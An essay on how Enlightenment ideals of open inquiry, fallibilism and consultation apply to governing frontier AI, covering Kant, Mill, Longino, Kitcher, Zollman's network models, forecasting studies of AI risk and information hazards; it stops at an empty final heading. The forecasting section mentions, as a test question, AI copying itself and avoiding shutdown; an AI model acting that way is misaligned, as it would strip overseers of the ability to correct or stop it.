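# Enlightenment Values and the Governance of Powerful Technologies, Including AI

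## The Enlightenment ideal and the claim made for it

The Enlightenment was an intellectual and political movement in eighteenth-century Europe and America. Its members held that people should settle questions about nature, government and religion by reason and evidence rather than by deferring to inherited authority. The word now also refers to a set of values, which people appeal to when they ask how a society should handle a technology that could transform or endanger it. Three of these values matter most for that question. Open inquiry is the freedom to question, investigate and criticise any claim in public. Fallibilism is the view that any belief, however well supported, may be wrong. Broad consultation means following a defined procedure to ask people beyond experts and owners before a decision is made.

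### Kant's essay

In 1783 a Berlin pastor, Johann Friedrich Zöllner, asked in print what enlightenment was, and several leading intellectuals replied. The most famous reply was *An Answer to the Question*, which the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant dated 30 September 1784.

Kant defines enlightenment as a person's emergence from "self-incurred immaturity". Immaturity is the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. It is self-incurred when the person has enough understanding but lacks the resolution and courage to use it, so a child's dependence on its parents would not count. Kant's standard case is an adult who relies on a book for his understanding, a spiritual adviser for his conscience and a doctor for his diet, because paying them is easier than judging for himself. Kant therefore gives the movement the motto *Sapere aude*, usually translated "dare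 to know".

Kant blames this condition on laziness and cowardice, but also on the self-appointed guardians who benefit from it. They keep people in leading-strings and then show them how dangerous it would be to walk alone. Kant thinks the danger is small, since people would learn to walk after a few falls. His case for freedom therefore depends on people surviving their mistakes. It would need some other support for an invention whose first serious accident might be irreversible.

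Kant doubts that many individuals will free themselves unaided, but he thinks a whole public may slowly do so if its rulers leave it free to make public use of reason. He uses "public" and "private" differently from modern usage. People use reason publicly when they address the entire reading public as scholars, and privately when they use it in a civil post or office. A civil servant's memo to her minister is therefore a private use of reason, while her pamphlet is a public one. Kant holds that the public use must always be free, but that a government may restrict the private use quite tightly without holding enlightenment back.

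Kant illustrates this with three examples. An officer on duty must obey an order without quibbling about whether it is useful, but he may publish his observations on the errors of the military service and let readers judge them. A citizen must pay his taxes, and the state may even punish him for making a scene when they are due, but he may argue in writing that they are unjust. A clergyman must teach his congregation the doctrines of the church that employs him, but as a scholar he is free, and in Kant's view obliged, to explain publicly where he thinks those doctrines are wrong. He would have to resign only if he found something in them contrary to the essence of religion.

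Kant sums up the arrangement in a command he gives to an enlightened ruler, plainly Frederick II of Prussia: argue as much as you like, but obey. He acknowledges that a king with a large and disciplined army can safely say this, while a republic might not dare to. The founding text of the tradition therefore combines almost unlimited freedom to argue with very limited freedom to act. According to the introduction to Kant's *What is Enlightenment?* in the collection German History in Documents and Images, the essay expresses the hope that free discussion would gradually turn absolute monarchy into self-government by the educated and propertied classes.

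Kant's discussion of religious oaths also bears on decisions about technology. He argues that any contract binding a church assembly by oath to a fixed set of doctrines for ever is void, because no age may prevent the next from correcting its knowledge. He allows, however, that a people could impose a restrictive order on itself for a specified short period while it waited for a better solution, provided everyone remained free to criticise the order in print.

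### The period and the values

Kant thought of enlightenment as an unfinished process. He said that he lived in an age of enlightenment, but not yet in an enlightened age. Historians more often use the word for a period. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enlightenment*, the period centred on the work of the French *philosophes* of the mid-eighteenth century, men of letters such as Voltaire and Diderot, with other centres in Scotland (David Hume, Adam Smith) and Germany (Moses Mendelssohn, Kant). It grew out of the scientific revolution of the two preceding centuries, and the Terror that followed the French Revolution is a convenient end point. The phrase "enlightened century" was already common in the 1760s, and Macmillan's *Terms of History* treats the choice of label as the movement's propaganda for itself.

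In an essay for The New York Review of Books, the historian Robert Darnton complained that scholars have stretched the word "Enlightenment" to cover nearly everything modern. He would limit it to a campaign by a self-conscious group of writers that took shape in early eighteenth-century Paris, but he accepts that the campaign produced values that outlived it.

Keeping the period apart from the values guards against arguing that the failings of the *philosophes* refute open inquiry or that their prestige proves its worth. It also shows how selective the modern list of values is. Darnton describes the *philosophes* as an elite who meant to enlighten society from above; Voltaire thought it better not to teach peasants to read, since someone had to plough the fields. That precedent offers little support for wide consultation today. The precedent for humility is also mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia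 entry gives a large place to scepticism, above all in the writings of Pierre Bayle, but it also describes thinkers who had great confidence in the human intellect.

Modern writers also differ on which values they choose. The essayist Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, lists political liberty, technological progress, and the belief that liberty leads to progress. Including progress already partly settles whether to build a risky technology. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later became the main staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan, made a more modest claim in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Republic of Letters* (2024). He argued that people facing rapid change in AI have little to guide them beyond history and their own experience, and that the virtues of the Enlightenment are therefore "our best starting point", which is much less than a policy.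 In practice he meant arguing in good faith with opponents, listening to them, and remembering how little he understood.

### The claim as an argument

Set out in steps, and without progress among its assumptions, the claim runs as follows.

1. Nobody reliably foresees what a powerful technology will do.
2. Open criticism finds errors better than authority does.
3. Relevant knowledge and interests lie scattered across society.
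4. So decisions about the technology should follow open debate and wide consultation, and should stay open to revision.

Examples of failed foresight are easy to find. Tabarrok points out that if artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) one day killed billions of people, the basic computer design named after John von Neumann would turn out to have been a catastrophic invention, which nobody would have predicted at the time. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) reported in September 2026 that the psychologist Steven Pinker, probably the best-known living defender of Enlightenment values, had admitted underestimating how capable large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would become. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, the philosopher Dan Williams saw "enormous uncertainty at almost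 every level" about where AI is heading, and thought this was one reason informed people disagree so sharply.

Still, premise 1 is too strong if it covers every effect. Tabarrok finds it plausible that people can often guess a technology's most immediate uses, and the danger of a bioweapon is obvious. The premise holds best for distant and indirect effects. It also doesn't favor either promoting or restricting a technology, because people who cannot foresee the harms cannot foresee the benefits either. In the argument, it has to support humility and the demand that decisions stay revisable, but advocates of precaution start from the same ignorance and often reach different conclusions.

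The case for open debate depends on premise 2. Kant mostly asserts it, and John Stuart Mill gave a fuller defence in the nineteenth century, arguing that no one is infallible enough to silence others. The word "better" makes the premise a comparison, so whether it is true may depend on the kind of error and on what critics need to see. It is hardest to defend when the information that would let critics check a claim would also let someone do damage.

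Premise 3 gives the reason for consulting people outside the laboratory and the ministry, and it contains two separate ideas. The idea about knowledge owes most to the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *Reflections from Aspen Institute's Socrates Seminar*, Ashley Kim summarises his view that people's habits, skills and local circumstances hold knowledge no authority could collect, and that progress comes from thousands of parallel experiments whose successes others copy. Hayek's own remedy was to let people act on what they know, which is a different policy from consulting them. Someone could accept everything he said about scattered knowledge and support the first policy without the second.

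The idea about interests supports consultation more strongly. John Palfrey, who heads the MacArthur Foundation, argues in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer* that a question such as how to balance surveillance against civil liberty has no single solution to compute, so citizens have to deliberate over it. His argument is about who is entitled to weigh competing goods, so it would hold even if experts knew all the facts.

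Step 4 is a conclusion about procedure, and it does not follow from the premises alone. It also requires assuming that the people affected deserve a say, that there is time to hear them, and that a society that chooses wrongly will still be able to change course. The last assumption extends to a whole society Kant's optimism that people learn to walk after a few falls. Whether past societies corrected their mistakes about new technologies is a historical question. Even a sound procedure may leave a choice among several incompatible policies.

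People who share Enlightenment values already disagree about what the procedure should be. In a later comment, Tabarrok denied that these values mean charging "blindly forward"; he thinks the dispute is about who should steer. He would leave most of the steering to researchers, entrepreneurs and philanthropists, because a government's mistakes tend to last a long time and leave nobody outside its control to develop a remedy. This is a serious argument for keeping decisions revisable, but it fits less well with wide consultation, since an entrepreneur who chooses his own project need not ask anyone.

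### Frontier AI in late 2026

Much of the current argument is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each is a computer program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer trains the model by using vast amounts of data to adjust these numbers automatically, until the program can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

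The American companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI lead the field. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models that anyone can download to reach a given level of ability within a year or so of the leaders. Chinese developers make some of these models, including Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

A company can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights (the trained parameters) on its own servers and let customers send requests, which allows it to choose its customers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model later. Google did this cautiously in autumn 2026, when it launched a new Gemini model but restricted access over safety concerns, as Liron Shapira mentioned in a summary of the week's news in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. The company can instead release open weights, which anyone can download, run and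 modify, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. Nobody can recall open weights, and whether to allow them for the strongest models is still a policy dispute.

*The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, describes a wave of critical security flaws that frontier AI systems had found in the core infrastructure of the internet by November 2026. Some people were calling it "Black October". This ability is dual-use, because a model that finds flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for attackers.

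### Three freedoms inside "openness"

People who call for openness about technology may be asking for the freedom to argue, to publish results, or to build and release. The software flaws illustrate the differences. A security researcher might argue in public that AI models have become dangerous hackers. She might also publish the working details of a flaw, perhaps before anyone has fixed it. A company might give everyone access to the model that found the flaw. Open inquiry covers the researcher's argument, but it does not by itself include a freedom to publish every result or build every device.

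The numbered argument supports these freedoms to different degrees. If criticism is how errors come to light, critics must be free to speak. They will usually need to see results as well, so premise 2 also supports publication, though less strongly. Support for building must come from elsewhere, such as Hayek's case for many parallel experiments. Kant had already separated argument from conduct in his example of an officer who may publish what he likes about the army but must still follow orders. The parallel is loose, because Kant was restricting people who held an office, while an AI company acts on its own account. But the example does show that it is possible to limit what people do without limiting what they may say.

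A person can consistently accept free argument about AI and reject an unrestricted freedom to build it, as Scott Alexander does. In a September 2026 dispute, Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who thinks AI may well destroy humanity, challenged Pinker to debate the danger in public, "anywhere, anytime". Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, writing that he believed in defending ideas against criticism but that formal debates before a voting audience were a spectator sport that rewarded zingers. Alexander agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that such events are bad for finding the truth, and answered Pinker's arguments in writing. The two men hardly differ on the freedom to argue. Yet Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 20% and, as IT之家 reported, wants governments to slow its development by international agreement.

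A critic could reply that the two freedoms are harder to separate than this suggests, because some errors show up only when somebody builds the technology and watches what it does. Pinker's letter could support this reply, because he holds that any intelligent system depends on knowledge of the world that only observation and experiment can supply. The same is presumably true of people trying to understand AI. The point counts against a permanent ban on all building, but much less against a slower pace or private testing before release. Pinker also accepts limits on building, since he favours careful safety engineering under independent oversight and human control. He and Alexander disagree about how large the danger is and how much restraint it justifies.

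## Open debate as a way of finding errors

The premise that open criticism is better than authority at finding errors owes most to the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued for it in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that even a government entirely at one with its people had no right to silence a single dissenter. He thought that silencing harmed the speaker less than everyone else. The people who disagreed with the speaker lost the most, because they missed the chance to learn that they were wrong or to see more clearly why they were right.

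### Mill's three arguments

An unpopular opinion may be true, partly true or false, and Mill has an argument for each possibility. Suppose that it is true.

1. Nobody is infallible, so any opinion that people want to silence may be true.
2. People correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, and they need discussion to work out what experience means.
3. If they silence a true opinion, they lose the chance to exchange their error for the truth.
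4. So nobody should silence an opinion because it seems false.

Premise 2 matters most here, because Mill had a low view of unaided human judgement. He wrote that on any question that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge it, and the hundredth is better only by comparison. He thought people still get many things right because their errors can be corrected. He held that even Newton's physics had no better safeguard than a standing invitation to the whole world to prove it wrong. Physicists did so in the twentieth century, when Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's.

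The argument from partial truth needs less from the dissenter.

1. Popular opinions are often true but seldom the whole truth.
2. An opposing opinion, even a largely mistaken one, often contains some of what is missing.
3. People will find the missing part only if someone is free to argue for it.
4. So silencing a mistaken opinion can leave the accepted one incomplete.

Mill's example was Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who attacked the eighteenth century's admiration for its own science and civilisation. Mill thought Rousseau's opponents were nearer the truth overall, but that Rousseau recognised exactly the truths they lacked. Critics of a new technology can be useful in the same way. Someone who exaggerates the danger of a chemical may still be the first to notice a real side effect.

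Mill's last argument grants the censor everything about the facts.

1. Suppose the accepted opinion is wholly true.
2. People who never hear anyone challenge it do not learn the reasons for it, and in time they lose their grip on what it means.
3. They then hold it as they would hold a prejudice. It has little effect on their conduct, and they cannot defend it against a plausible objection.
4. So even a true opinion needs opponents.

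Mill called a true belief that goes unchallenged a "dead dogma". He admired the Catholic Church's practice of appointing a devil's advocate to argue against a proposed saint, and he wanted teachers to supply objections where real opponents had disappeared. But this remedy exposes a weakness in his argument for free speech. If the aim is to keep a true belief vigorous, staged objections in a classroom might be enough, and a government could permit those while banning real dissent. Mill's answer was that students need to hear objections from people who believe them. This is plausible, but it is a claim about psychology, and it supports liberty less strongly than the possibility that the dissenter is right.

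### Does silencing assume infallibility?

Mill argued that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility". He also raised the obvious objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on their own fallible judgement, and nobody accuses them of thinking themselves infallible. On this view, forbidding a doctrine they honestly believe to be harmful should be treated no differently.

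Mill argued that people, including those in government, may act on beliefs they are far from certain of, as long as others remain free to refute them. A finance minister who raises a tax still leaves economists free to show that it is a mistake. If she bans criticism of the tax, she makes it harder for anyone, including herself, to discover a mistake, and she loses her reason to be confident that the tax is right.

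The reply works well against a censor who thinks the opinion is false, but some censors have another reason. For example, if a newspaper learns that a bank may be insolvent, a regulator might ask the editor to hold the story until Monday because a weekend panic could ruin the bank. The regulator may well think the story is true, and she doesn't claim to be infallible about it or even to know.

Mill considered a version of this case, in which a government protects a belief because it is useful rather than because it is true. He answered that the government still assumes it is infallible, but in judging usefulness instead of truth. Whether an opinion is harmful is itself a matter of opinion, and people need to debate it as much as anything else. He added that they cannot debate it fairly while the law forbids them to discuss whether the opinion is true, since a belief's truth is part of its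 usefulness.

The first half of that answer does apply to the regulator. She could be wrong about the panic, and somebody should be able to tell her so. But a person who acts on a fallible estimate of danger is in the same position as the finance minister, provided that others can challenge the restriction. The second half is less convincing outside the cases Mill had in mind, which were belief in God, a future life and conventional morality. There the supposed harm came from people changing their beliefs. With a working method for breaking into a water company's computers, everyone can agree that the method works, and its working is what makes it dangerous. The public can argue about whether to withhold it without reading it. (Such cases are information hazards, risks that arise because true information spreads and lets someone cause harm.)

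An authority can suppress material because it is dangerous without claiming to be certain that it is false. But Mill's argument still rules out suppressing debate about that decision. Kant also required that such debate stay open when he allowed a people to bind itself to a restrictive order for a short time. This condition is hard to meet in full because critics who cannot see the withheld material will struggle to judge how dangerous it is.

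### The corn dealer

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill explains where he thinks speech loses its protection. Someone may publish in the press the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish him for voicing it to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house, or for handing it round the mob on a placard.

Some scholars take Mill's corn dealer example as evidence that he would let the state censor any sufficiently harmful opinion. Jacobson (2021), in *A Defense of Mill's Argument for the "Practical Inseparability" of the Liberties*, rejects that reading. He thinks Mill meant that nobody may censor an opinion for being false, immoral or even harmful, and that the example marks a distinction that any workable idea of free speech needs. On Jacobson's account, Mill held that people have a right to protection only of certain interests, and free expression can damage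 interests that fall outside that right.

The case supports Jacobson on one important point. The opinion that corn dealers starve the poor could easily hurt their business or turn their neighbours against them, yet Mill leaves the press free to print it. The law punishes incitement in particular circumstances, not the opinion itself. Those circumstances also fit Mill's wider argument, because newspaper readers have time to hear a reply, while a mob at the dealer's door may act before anyone can give one.

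By the same reasoning, someone may publish a pamphlet that accuses AI companies of gambling with everybody's lives, but may not shout its contents to an angry crowd outside an engineer's home. The case is much less helpful for judging technical instructions. A recipe for a weapon can cause harm without exciting or persuading anyone, and a reader can use it years later.

### What criticism needs in order to work

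Ending censorship does not guarantee that criticism will find errors, because the criticism may go unread or the people it concerns may ignore it. The American philosopher of science Helen Longino addressed this problem in books published in 1990 and 2002. *Two Millian Arguments* (Eigi 2012) explains her account and its debt to Mill.

Longino observes that data do not by themselves settle which hypothesis they support. Researchers connect the two through background assumptions, and they seldom notice their own. For example, researchers studying sex differences in the brain may assume that brains come in two distinct types, and may check every measurement without ever questioning that assumption. Someone who does not share it has to point it out. Longino therefore attributes objectivity to communities more than to individuals, and holds that a community is objective to the degree that it meets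 four conditions.

- **Venues.** There are recognised public places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- **Uptake.** The community responds to criticism, by defending its claims and assumptions or by changing them.
- **Shared standards.** Critics and their targets agree well enough on what counts as a relevant objection and an adequate answer. The standards are themselves open to criticism.
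- **Tempered equality of authority.** Rank, money and political power do not decide whose criticism counts. The equality is "tempered" because expertise still does.

Debates about AI have many venues for opinion, such as the personal websites where Pinker and Alexander answered each other, but fewer for evidence. Longino named secrecy and the private ownership of results among the things that keep criticism from being heard, and both are common in an industry where a few companies keep the strongest models on their own servers. Outside critics can publish what they like about such a model but often cannot examine it. This also damages equality of authority, because when an employee of a leading company and an outsider disagree about what the company's unreleased systems can do, the public has little basis for judging between them except who they are.

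AI debates most clearly fail the condition of shared standards, at least when the subject is human extinction. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) discusses the habit of giving a single probability that AI will destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had just put it above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the stronger complaint that these estimates, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast a policymaker sees, do not come from a validated model or method. If one person says 10% and another says 0.1%, neither can point to a mistake in how the other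 reached the number.

Narrower questions are easier to settle. Researchers can check whether a model completes a software task, and forecasters can wait to see whether an AI accident costs a billion pounds. Harford describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which uses AI forecasters to predict disasters of several sizes. It starts with ones small enough for people to observe, in the hope that the record on small losses will be informative about large ones. This would give the two sides a common standard, but only if small AI disasters and total ones have similar causes.

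### Kitcher's case against unrestricted inquiry

A community that meets Longino's conditions still has to release its findings into a society that may not meet them. The philosopher Philip Kitcher based an objection on this in a 1997 article and in his book *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He had in mind research into whether differences of race or sex have a biological basis.

In Eigi's account, Kitcher reads Mill as valuing free speech for the sake of a more basic freedom, each person's freedom to pursue a good life in his or her own way. Kitcher then describes a society in which some groups are worse off, partly because many people half believe that those groups are naturally inferior. He argues that research on this belief is subject to two asymmetries, one political and one epistemic. The political asymmetry is that a study supporting the belief revives it and makes life harder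 for the group, while a study contradicting it does little to remove the prejudice. The epistemic asymmetry is that scientists and the public both overrate findings of inequality and underrate refutations.

A made-up calculation shows how these conditions combine. Suppose the evidence is ambiguous, so that an honest study is equally likely to support the prejudice or to count against it. If a result that supports the prejudice costs the group ten units of well-being and a result against it restores one, the study causes an average loss of 4.5 units, even though nobody cheated. Kitcher concludes that scientists should not pursue research that meets these conditions. Mill would reply that false doctrines do only short-term damage before discussion corrects them, but Kitcher is concerned with the people who suffer that damage now.

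The studies Kitcher discusses do harm only because their audience is biased, whereas an information hazard, such as a method for making a weapon, would be dangerous even if everyone were perfectly fair-minded.

Kitcher nevertheless opposed official bans, because he thought a public already inclined to believe in natural inequality would suppose that the government was hiding an "uncomfortable truth", and the ban would strengthen the prejudice. He preferred that scientists treat restraint as a moral duty, although he admitted that careers and public attention push them the other way. Victor (2013), in *Scientific Research and Human Rights*, calls his position the banning dilemma, in which a society that accepted moral equality would not need the ban and one that did not would see it as illegitimate. She argues that his alternative fails in the same way. People who would distrust a law would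 presumably also distrust an agreement among scientists to keep quiet. She also thinks Kitcher forgets that explicit limits exist to protect vulnerable groups.

Restraint has another drawback. Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin pointed out that if conscientious researchers leave a field, people who think existing inequalities are fair will take it over. Kitcher replied that in some cases nobody would take up the abandoned work, and that in others conscientious scientists could still expose the fallacies in that work.

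Eigi uses Longino's conditions to propose an answer that restricts nobody. For Longino, a research programme that ignores good criticism fails the test of uptake, so other scientists are entitled to deny that its conclusions are knowledge. They can also start rival programmes with different assumptions. Kitcher himself gave an example from primatology. Primatologists concentrated on aggression between males when most of them were men, but studied a wider range of behaviour and produced new hypotheses after women entered the field.

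This is a good way to improve science, and it avoids the backlash that Kitcher feared, but it does less for the people he wanted to protect. A newspaper can report a finding that most specialists reject, and readers who already overrate such findings may not care that it failed the test of uptake. Eigi also concedes that an assumption everyone in a community shares may go uncriticized, however open the discussion is.

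### When more communication misleads

The problem Kitcher describes comes from a biased audience. Kevin Zollman, an American philosopher, showed that a community can also go wrong when all its members are honest, unbiased and good at statistics. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he used a model from two economists to study how widely scientists should share their results.

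In the model, ten doctors have an old treatment that cures exactly half of patients. A new treatment cures 50.1%, but the doctors know only that it cures either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each starts with a random degree of confidence that the new treatment is better. The model then repeats a set of steps.

1. Every doctor who thinks the new treatment more likely to be better gives it to a batch of patients. The others use the old one, from which nobody learns anything new.
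2. Each doctor sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.
3. She revises her confidence by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

If at any point all ten doctors favour the old treatment, the trials stop. No further evidence arrives, and the community is stuck with the wrong answer.

This can easily happen. When *k* patients out of *n* recover, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by (0.501/0.499) raised to the power 2*k* − *n*. A batch of 1,000 patients should produce about 501 recoveries, but roughly one batch in six produces 485 or fewer by chance. A result of 485 multiplies the odds by about 0.89, so a doctor who was 52% confident in the new treatment drops to 49% and goes back to the old one.

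The effect of an unlucky batch of results depends on who else sees it. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each shares results only with her two neighbours, the batch discourages at most three of them. The others carry on testing, and their later results can restore the doubters' confidence. If every doctor sees all the results, their confidence rises and falls together, and a run of bad luck near the start can end the trials.

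Zollman found that a fully connected community of researchers settles on an answer faster than a less connected one, but is less likely to be right. In one rerun of the model, with ten researchers and a difference between the treatments of 0.1 percentage points, the community reached the right answer 89% of the time when everyone shared results with everyone else, and 97% of the time when each researcher shared only with two neighbors in a ring.

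Other philosophers varied the model's settings and found that the benefit of limited contact did not hold up across them. They concluded that telling real scientists to communicate less would be bad advice. Zollman (2025) reviews nearly two decades of such work and sees no simple relation between the shape of a network and the quality of its members' beliefs. An earlier paper of his, *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (2012), modelled increased contact between people with opposed views and found that it often, but not always, helped them reach agreement and the truth.

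Small changes to the doctors' psychology can also keep them from agreeing on the truth. In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall had each doctor put less trust in evidence from people whose beliefs were far from her own. Their communities could then split into two lasting camps, one of them wrong, although everyone was still gathering evidence. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), by the same two philosophers, found that a wish to act like one's neighbours generally makes an accurate consensus harder to reach.

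Zollman's model counts against the idea that more exchange always means fewer errors. It is not an argument for censorship, since the doctors in his ring may say what they like. The fully connected community fails because nobody keeps testing the unpopular option. Mill wanted dissenters to be free to speak, and on a hard question a community may also need some of them to keep acting on their view after the majority has decided. This problem does not arise in Condorcet's jury theorem, the best-known mathematical argument for trusting groups, because the theorem assumes that people judge independently.

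### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Most public debates about AI are short and badly matched, which makes them a poor test of what argument can do. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, ran a much better test in April and May 2023. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes how people who disagreed strongly worked together to find out why.

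The institute recruited 22 people, 11 on each side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were experts suggested by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

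They were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, by 2100.

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's figure was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Many participants did not credit the arguments even for the changes they made.

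Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain their disagreement. Both groups put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at around 90%, but they differed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Their estimates of long-term harm were surprisingly close. Concerned participants gave a 40% chance, and sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would bring about extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

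Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. The remaining disagreement was about more basic assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

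Readers of the institute's summary also argued about that difference. One suggested that the concerned group had no choice, since anyone predicting something unprecedented must reason from theory. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. The participants disagreed about how much such arguments should count, and they again lacked the shared standard Longino describes, because neither group had a test that the other was bound to accept.

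Past accuracy has so far not favored either superforecasters or subject experts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 short-term forecasts from a larger tournament it held in 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported that the two groups had done equally well overall.

The institute's later surveys produced different results from the 2023 study. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. Experts gave a 35% chance, and superforecasters 34%, that AI would rank with electricity as the technology of a century by 2040. Both groups gave roughly another one-in-three chance that its impact would be even bigger. The gap between their average forecasts on a ten-point scale of impact had halved in nine months, mainly because the superforecasters had raised theirs.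 In the following survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters were more worried than experts, giving a 70% chance, against the experts' 62%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

The later panel's forecasts don't show that the argument of 2023 has been settled. The institute chose the concerned group because its members were alarmed about AI, while the later panel draws on a wide range of scientists, economists and people in industry. The later panel also considered a different catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Any convergence in forecasts has been about AI's general impact. The panel is also a survey, in which nobody has to persuade an opponent, and events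 probably changed the superforecasters' views more than arguments did.

### What debate does without agreement

Similar exercises in other fields suggest that the 2023 result was normal. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars who had done research with their opponents. Few had given up their original theory. Most thought that the work was harder than usual but of higher quality, and that they better understood when each side's theory held. All the respondents had finished, or nearly finished, a project, so the survey probably leaves out the worst experiences.

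Debate can at least show people what they disagree about. The working paper *Why They Disagree* sorts disputes about AI risk on a popular podcast into disagreements over definitions, facts, causes and morals. An experiment may resolve a dispute about facts, but it won't resolve one about morals. In the 2023 project, the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory, and the concerned group said that years of progress without such abilities would reassure them. A government that has to act before the two sides agree can use those answers to decide what to measure.

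Open debate may benefit bystanders more than the people arguing. Mill expected it to help calmer bystanders who heard both sides, but he doubted that it would make partisans less partisan and thought it might even harden them. Neither the 2023 project nor the survey of scholars tested the effect on bystanders, since both recorded only what the participants thought.

The institute found that, for both groups in 2023, a highly informative question about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. That may be sensible, since peers often notice evidence that one has missed. But when people change their minds because their colleagues did, ten converts are weaker evidence than ten people who each reached the view independently, and a group can talk itself into an error much as Zollman's doctors could. Bystanders therefore have reason to be careful about what they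 infer from a change of opinion among experts.

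## When publishing knowledge is dangerous

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes many kinds of information hazard, or risk from spreading true information. A data hazard is a dangerous detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details, because knowing that something is possible may be enough to start a capable group working on it. This was one reason for wartime secrecy about nuclear fission. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which available facts would be useful for doing harm. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his side had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how easy they were to make.

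Mill's case for letting people air opinions depends on others replying to them, but a reply can't stop a harmful method from working. One capable reader is also enough to do harm with a method, whereas Mill's example of a dangerous opinion, that corn dealers starve the poor, needs a crowd to act on it.

If someone publishes a weakness in a product and the maker fixes it, users end up safer than if everyone had kept quiet. Whether publishing does good therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can fix the weakness, and how soon.

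### Who gains from disclosure

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, developed the idea of an offence-defence balance for knowledge in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). The balance describes whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

The danger of publishing depends largely on what attackers would know anyway. If criminals have probably found a weakness already, their potential victims learn far more from publication than they do. The danger also depends on how well each side can use the knowledge. A paper that only specialists can follow may be useless to a lone criminal but valuable to a company's engineers. Finally, defenders must be able to act on what they learn. Publication may draw more people into looking for a solution, but a good solution has to exist and reach everyone at risk at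 a tolerable cost.

By these tests, software flaws are usually good candidates for publication. A researcher who finds one typically tells the maker privately, allows a fixed period for a fix (90 days is common) and then publishes. The maker writes a single patch and sends it to millions of machines. Attackers often find the same flaws independently, so silence would protect users less than it seems to. The deadline also puts pressure on makers who would rather do nothing.

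Disclosure works less well for mechanical locks. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and universities use. Locksmiths objected, although some of them had known about it for years. Building owners learned what insiders had kept from them, but they had to pay for new locks to act on it.

The fix for a virus may be a vaccine, which takes months or years to develop, test and give to billions of people. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about disclosure from computer security without checking whether the comparison held. Some harmful uses of AI have no patch. If a new technique produces convincing fake videos, for example, no software update can stop people from believing them.

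The balance between the harms and benefits of publishing can also change with time. The details of a software flaw mostly help attackers the day before it is patched, but a year later they mostly help defenders, including people writing new programs. So the practical choice is often when to publish and whom to tell first, and often several groups could each make that choice alone.

### The unilateralist's curse

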